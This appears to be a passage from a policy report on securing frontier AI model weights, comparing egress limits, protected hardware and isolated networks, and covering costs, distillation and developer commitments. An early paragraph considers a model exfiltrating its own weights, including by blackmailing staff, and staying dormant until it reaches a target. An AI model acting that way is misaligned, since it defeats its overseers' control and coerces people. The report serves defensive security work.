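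The lack of known thefts does not show that the networks would withstand an attack by a state. A government that discovered a theft might keep it secret, and a capable attacker would try to leave no trace. Better evidence would come from a test in which a skilled team starts with control of the inference servers and tries to get a file as large as the weights off the network.

We can learn even less from the deployments about how well an isolated network resists the model itself. In its web version of the insider-risk memo, Apollo Research says self-exfiltration could amount to theft of government or contractor property, and also lists blackmail of the people who develop or deploy a model. A model on an isolated network could use blackmail to get someone to carry its weights out on a drive. A long period of good behaviour doesn't rule this out. As Help Net Security points out, some malware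 stays inactive until it reaches a real target, and no one can tell what a model will do by looking at its weights.

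## Choosing among the measures: coverage, cost and adoption

A frontier developer has to protect the same weights in all five environments that RAND distinguishes, whereas a government agency can isolate one network for one purpose. An attacker will look for the weakest environment, and none of the three measures works well in all five.

| Environment | Egress limit | Protected hardware | Isolated network |
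|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Works within one site; fails if sites have to exchange gradients | Hides the weights from the host, but not from someone who can change the training program | Works best, because training needs no live connection; poisoned data can still get in |
| Research on trained models | Works if the analysis stays inside; fails if researchers export layer outputs in bulk | Fits badly, because research tools read the weights directly | Works, without live web access or remote work |
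| Internal deployment | Can give a guarantee, because staff need little data | Works with a fixed program | Works if staff sit on the same network |
| Public API | Delays theft; can't give a mass-market service a guarantee | Works best, but current chips depend on the host processor | Fails, because customers have to connect |
| Customer's premises | Fails if the customer controls the cables | The only measure the developer still controls, but $1,000 of equipment may defeat it | Keeps outsiders away, but not the customer's own administrators |

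The next table compares the costs. The rents use the H100 prices that Air and colleagues report, $2.50 to $4 an hour per accelerator.

| Measure | Speed | Money | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Little effect on text below the cap; queues at peak times; almost no room for video | A limiter and a counter for each cable | Writing compression software, shrinking logs, tracing cables |
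| Protected hardware | Loss of 1–3% in well-tuned inference and 10–13% in training | For inference, up to 30 extra accelerators per 1,000, or $0.7–1 million a year | Tuning the software, and auditing every new version |
| Isolated network | Hours of delay for each repair to a training program | Shielded buildings, and $100,000–160,000 of idle accelerators for each four-hour repair to a run on 10,000 | At least nine people for each room in continuous use, plus code review and data screening |

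A training run that needs 10,000 accelerators would need another 1,100 to 1,500 to keep its speed on protected hardware. Renting these extra accelerators costs $24 million to $52 million a year. An isolated network already keeps outsiders away from a training run, so a developer with a limited budget should first protect the hardware that serves its public API. It should also keep its most dangerous models off customers' premises until accelerators and their host processors can resist physical attack.

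### An order of work

A developer should start by deleting spare copies and cutting the number of people who can reach the weights. This costs little, and it makes every later step cheaper, because each remaining copy needs its own guards, hardware and share of the egress allowance. Cutting access also reduces the risk from insiders. If an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of recruiting any given employee, the annual chance of recruiting at least one is 63 per cent when 1,000 people can copy the weights and 5 per cent when 50 can.

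For the rest of the groundwork, a developer can use RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026). It lists 262 controls against 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a company can introduce them gradually within six to 12 months, which means five to ten a week.

RAND adapted the controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. The SL5 draft builds on the same catalogue, so a developer can keep its SL3 controls and add to them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also recommends starting from this catalogue, because the common security standards don't cover AI training. FAI wants developers to treat the storage for versions saved during training as a highly privileged system, since each one is a portable copy of the model.

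Egress limits come next, because a developer can't cap total outgoing data until it knows where the copies of the weights are and which cables leave the building. It can set software quotas immediately, measure outgoing data for a few weeks, and then install a hardware limiter set just above what the service needs. Limiters and counters use existing parts, whereas the accelerators and buildings that SL5 requires take years to build.

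Those years are a reason to begin the slowest work at the same time as the quickest. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029, and then able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In a timetable that meets this goal, much of the work overlaps:

| Time from the start | Finish | Begin |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | List of copies and cables; deletion of spare copies; cuts in access | Contracts for chip features; choice of sites; staff vetting |
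| Months 4–12 | The remaining SL3 controls; counters, then hardware limiters | Construction; a small isolated office as a trial |
| Second year | Protected hardware for the public API | Tests of training and research inside an enclave |
| By 2028 or 2029 | Shielded sites, suitable accelerators and vetted staff | A switch to SL5, if the developer decides on one |

The Task Force wants developers to be able to work under SL5 restrictions from 2028 but doesn't ask them to start then, so they can put off most of the daily inconvenience until a model justifies it. But a developer that waits until tests show a finished model is dangerous may have to keep that model on a less secure network for six months. Even with outgoing traffic capped at 0.5 Mbit/s, about a terabyte can leave in that time, five times what RAND counts as the useful part of the example model's weights. The developer should therefore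 decide whether to adopt the restrictions before training begins, based on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

The target date may also be too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A developer that became ready at the end of 2029 and then took six months to switch would not start protecting such models this way until mid-2030.

### Using the model in place

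An attacker who can't take the weights may still be able to use the model where it is, most simply by opening an account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes groups that misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. In Anthropic's view, the main danger is that AI helps attackers at every stage of an intrusion, so they can attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources.

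An attacker who uses the model in place gets its full abilities, but only until the developer notices and closes the account. Filters on prompts and answers still apply, though an intruder who controls an inference server can bypass them. Limiting egress doesn't help much against such an intruder, because even a 0.5 Mbit/s link can carry more than a billion tokens of ordinary text a day. Neither does protected hardware, which answers prompts whether or not the sender is authorized. The developer can look for such use by comparing the accelerators' working hours with the requests on record.

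### Distillation through the model's answers

Since February 2026, American companies and officials have publicly accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Starks (2026) reported one of the early accusations in *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities*. The White House followed in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), presidential adviser Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

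The most detailed official account of distillation is a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 8 September 2026. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The models concerned include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy.

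An egress limit sized to protect the weights does little against distillation. Ten billion tokens of ordinary text take up 45 gigabytes, about 2 per cent of the size of the example's weights, and cross a 0.5 Mbit/s link in just over eight days. Limits on each account, identity checks and withholding the model's reasoning are more useful. But attackers can also buy conversations from third parties, as Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. A buyer doesn't need an account that the developer could close.

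How well distillation replaces the weights is disputed. Ten billion tokens are one four-thousandth of what the example model trains on, enough to improve an existing model but far too few to build a comparable one from scratch. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the ability of its model Kimi K3 comes from distillation and how much from the company's engineers. Kimi K3 still lagged behind the leading American models when it was released in July 2026. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation.

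An imitator also needs computing power for training. Transformer quotes leaked remarks to investors in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Someone who stole the weights in the example could run a copy on 14 large accelerators. For a country short of chips, distillation is therefore a much weaker substitute for stealing weights than it appears from the number of tokens.

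### Theft of the methods

A rival can also steal the knowledge of how to train such a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their July 2026 report for RAND, call this knowledge algorithmic insights, which include model designs, ways of selecting data, and techniques for improving a model after its main training. They cite research finding that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a thief whose own methods were a year out of date could use stolen current ones to reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing.

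Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods are worth more than any single model, because a thief can reuse them in every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more useful by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, although they would not have gained a working model. To benefit, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them.

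The three measures do little to protect methods, which people carry in their heads. The 20 experts RAND consulted considered espionage through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few employees know all of it. At the highest security level, its list of protections includes on-site living quarters. A company may reasonably protect its weights much more strongly than its methods.

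| | Stolen weights | Use in place | Distillation | Stolen methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | The whole model | The whole model, while access lasts | Part of its ability, in another model | Cheaper and better training |
| What else the attacker needs | 14–34 accelerators for a copy of the example | An account or control of a server | A base model and chips for training | Chips, data and engineers |
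| What the developer can do afterwards | Nothing technical | Close the access | Stop further collection | Nothing technical |

Using the model on the developer's own systems comes closest to having the weights, but the developer can end that access. Distilling the model or stealing the developer's methods gives an attacker something lasting, but takes more computing and time. Protecting the weights is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to use these slower or less dependable alternatives.

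### What the developers promise

Anthropic has published the most about its weight security. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and its report on them says the security measures protect the weights against non-state threats. That month it also changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under a state's influence, from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by states.

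Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the industry recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Recommending SL4 to the industry is a weaker commitment than promising to reach it by a set date.

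In its regular risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic admits that its protections are not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, according to Gupta. Anthropic adds that no leading developer has reached the necessary level. This fits the Financial Times report that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. However, Anthropic disputes how the Financial Times describes those assessments, because RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

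Anthropic counts its own models among the threats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also committed to reporting on sabotage risk for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These assessments cover everything a misaligned model might do, so they don't show how well the barriers around the weights would stop one from copying itself out.

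The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls for models with a "High" capability rating but doesn't set a target on RAND's scale of security levels (SLs). It also no longer allows results on self-replication to delay a release. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale. They recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. For models that might deceive their overseers, DeepMind's framework relies mainly on monitoring the models' reasoning.

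Outsiders can compare these promises but can hardly check them. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers of its risk reports, though thezvi quotes the company as saying only that it will "work towards a practice of" full public review. Anthropic also has not published the size of its egress caps. A more useful disclosure would be for an independent assessor with access to the systems to report how many of the 262 controls on RAND's SL3 list are in place, which could be done without revealing which ones are missing.

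### Official guidance and binding rules

In July 2026 NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It divides AI data centres into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and compares these data centres with scientific supercomputers. The guidance is voluntary and covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, power and cooling equipment, suppliers and staff to separate work.

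The NIST draft is a basis for later guidelines and does not replace the SL5 draft. Its storage zone may exchange data, and even models, with outside systems, which is normal for a commercial data centre but must be prevented in an isolated network. A developer can use the NIST zones to list its routes out, then apply stricter limits to those that lead from the weights.

Binding law is less specific. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. Neither law sets an egress cap or a RAND security level. In the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the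 Frontier Act in July 2026. According to Transformer, it would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a different power from setting security standards in advance.

IAPS wants a dedicated standard that governments could write into their purchasing and export rules, and that companies could use to show insurers and customers how secure they are. It also wants companies to tell governments about incidents, and points out that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards. It considers four elements critical to such a regime, including leadership, which a technical standard can't provide.

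### Security under competition

Rosen, a former White House official, warns that strict security could slow a company's work, and many people doubt that a company can adopt it and stay competitive with rivals that don't. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts largely agreed that strong measures were needed and would have a high cost, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity were more doubtful about shielded rooms than those from intelligence agencies, who mostly considered them essential. However, the team asked about protecting methods, not weights.

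The loss of computing speed is a weak reason to refuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the annual growth in computing for frontier training at about fivefold and the annual gain from better methods at about threefold, or fifteenfold together. At that pace, a developer that loses 13 per cent of its training speed falls behind by

ln(1 / 0.87) / ln 15 ≈ 0.05 years, or about 19 days.

A slowdown in research is more serious because it accumulates. Suppose isolation slows the search for better methods by a fifth. After two years, the gain from new methods is 3^1.6 ≈ 5.8 instead of 3^2 = 9, and the developer is about two months behind. If research is half as fast, the delay is five to six months. A developer can measure this slowdown by moving one research team to an isolated office and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

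How much a two-month delay matters depends on the rival. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times the effective computing power that DeepSeek has in total. A company with such a lead over its foreign competitors can tolerate some delay, and a theft of its weights would erase far more of that lead. Between two American companies with similar computing power, two months could decide who releases the better model first, and the slower one would bear the whole burden of protection that also benefits everyone else. IAPS expects companies to underinvest in security because much of the damage from a breach falls on others.

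Requiring all leading American developers to adopt the measures would remove most of the disadvantage that one of them would face by adopting them alone. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen adds that they would need the government's help, including classified assessments of the threat. A foreign developer outside the rule could still save time and money by skipping the measures, but its own weights would be easier to steal.
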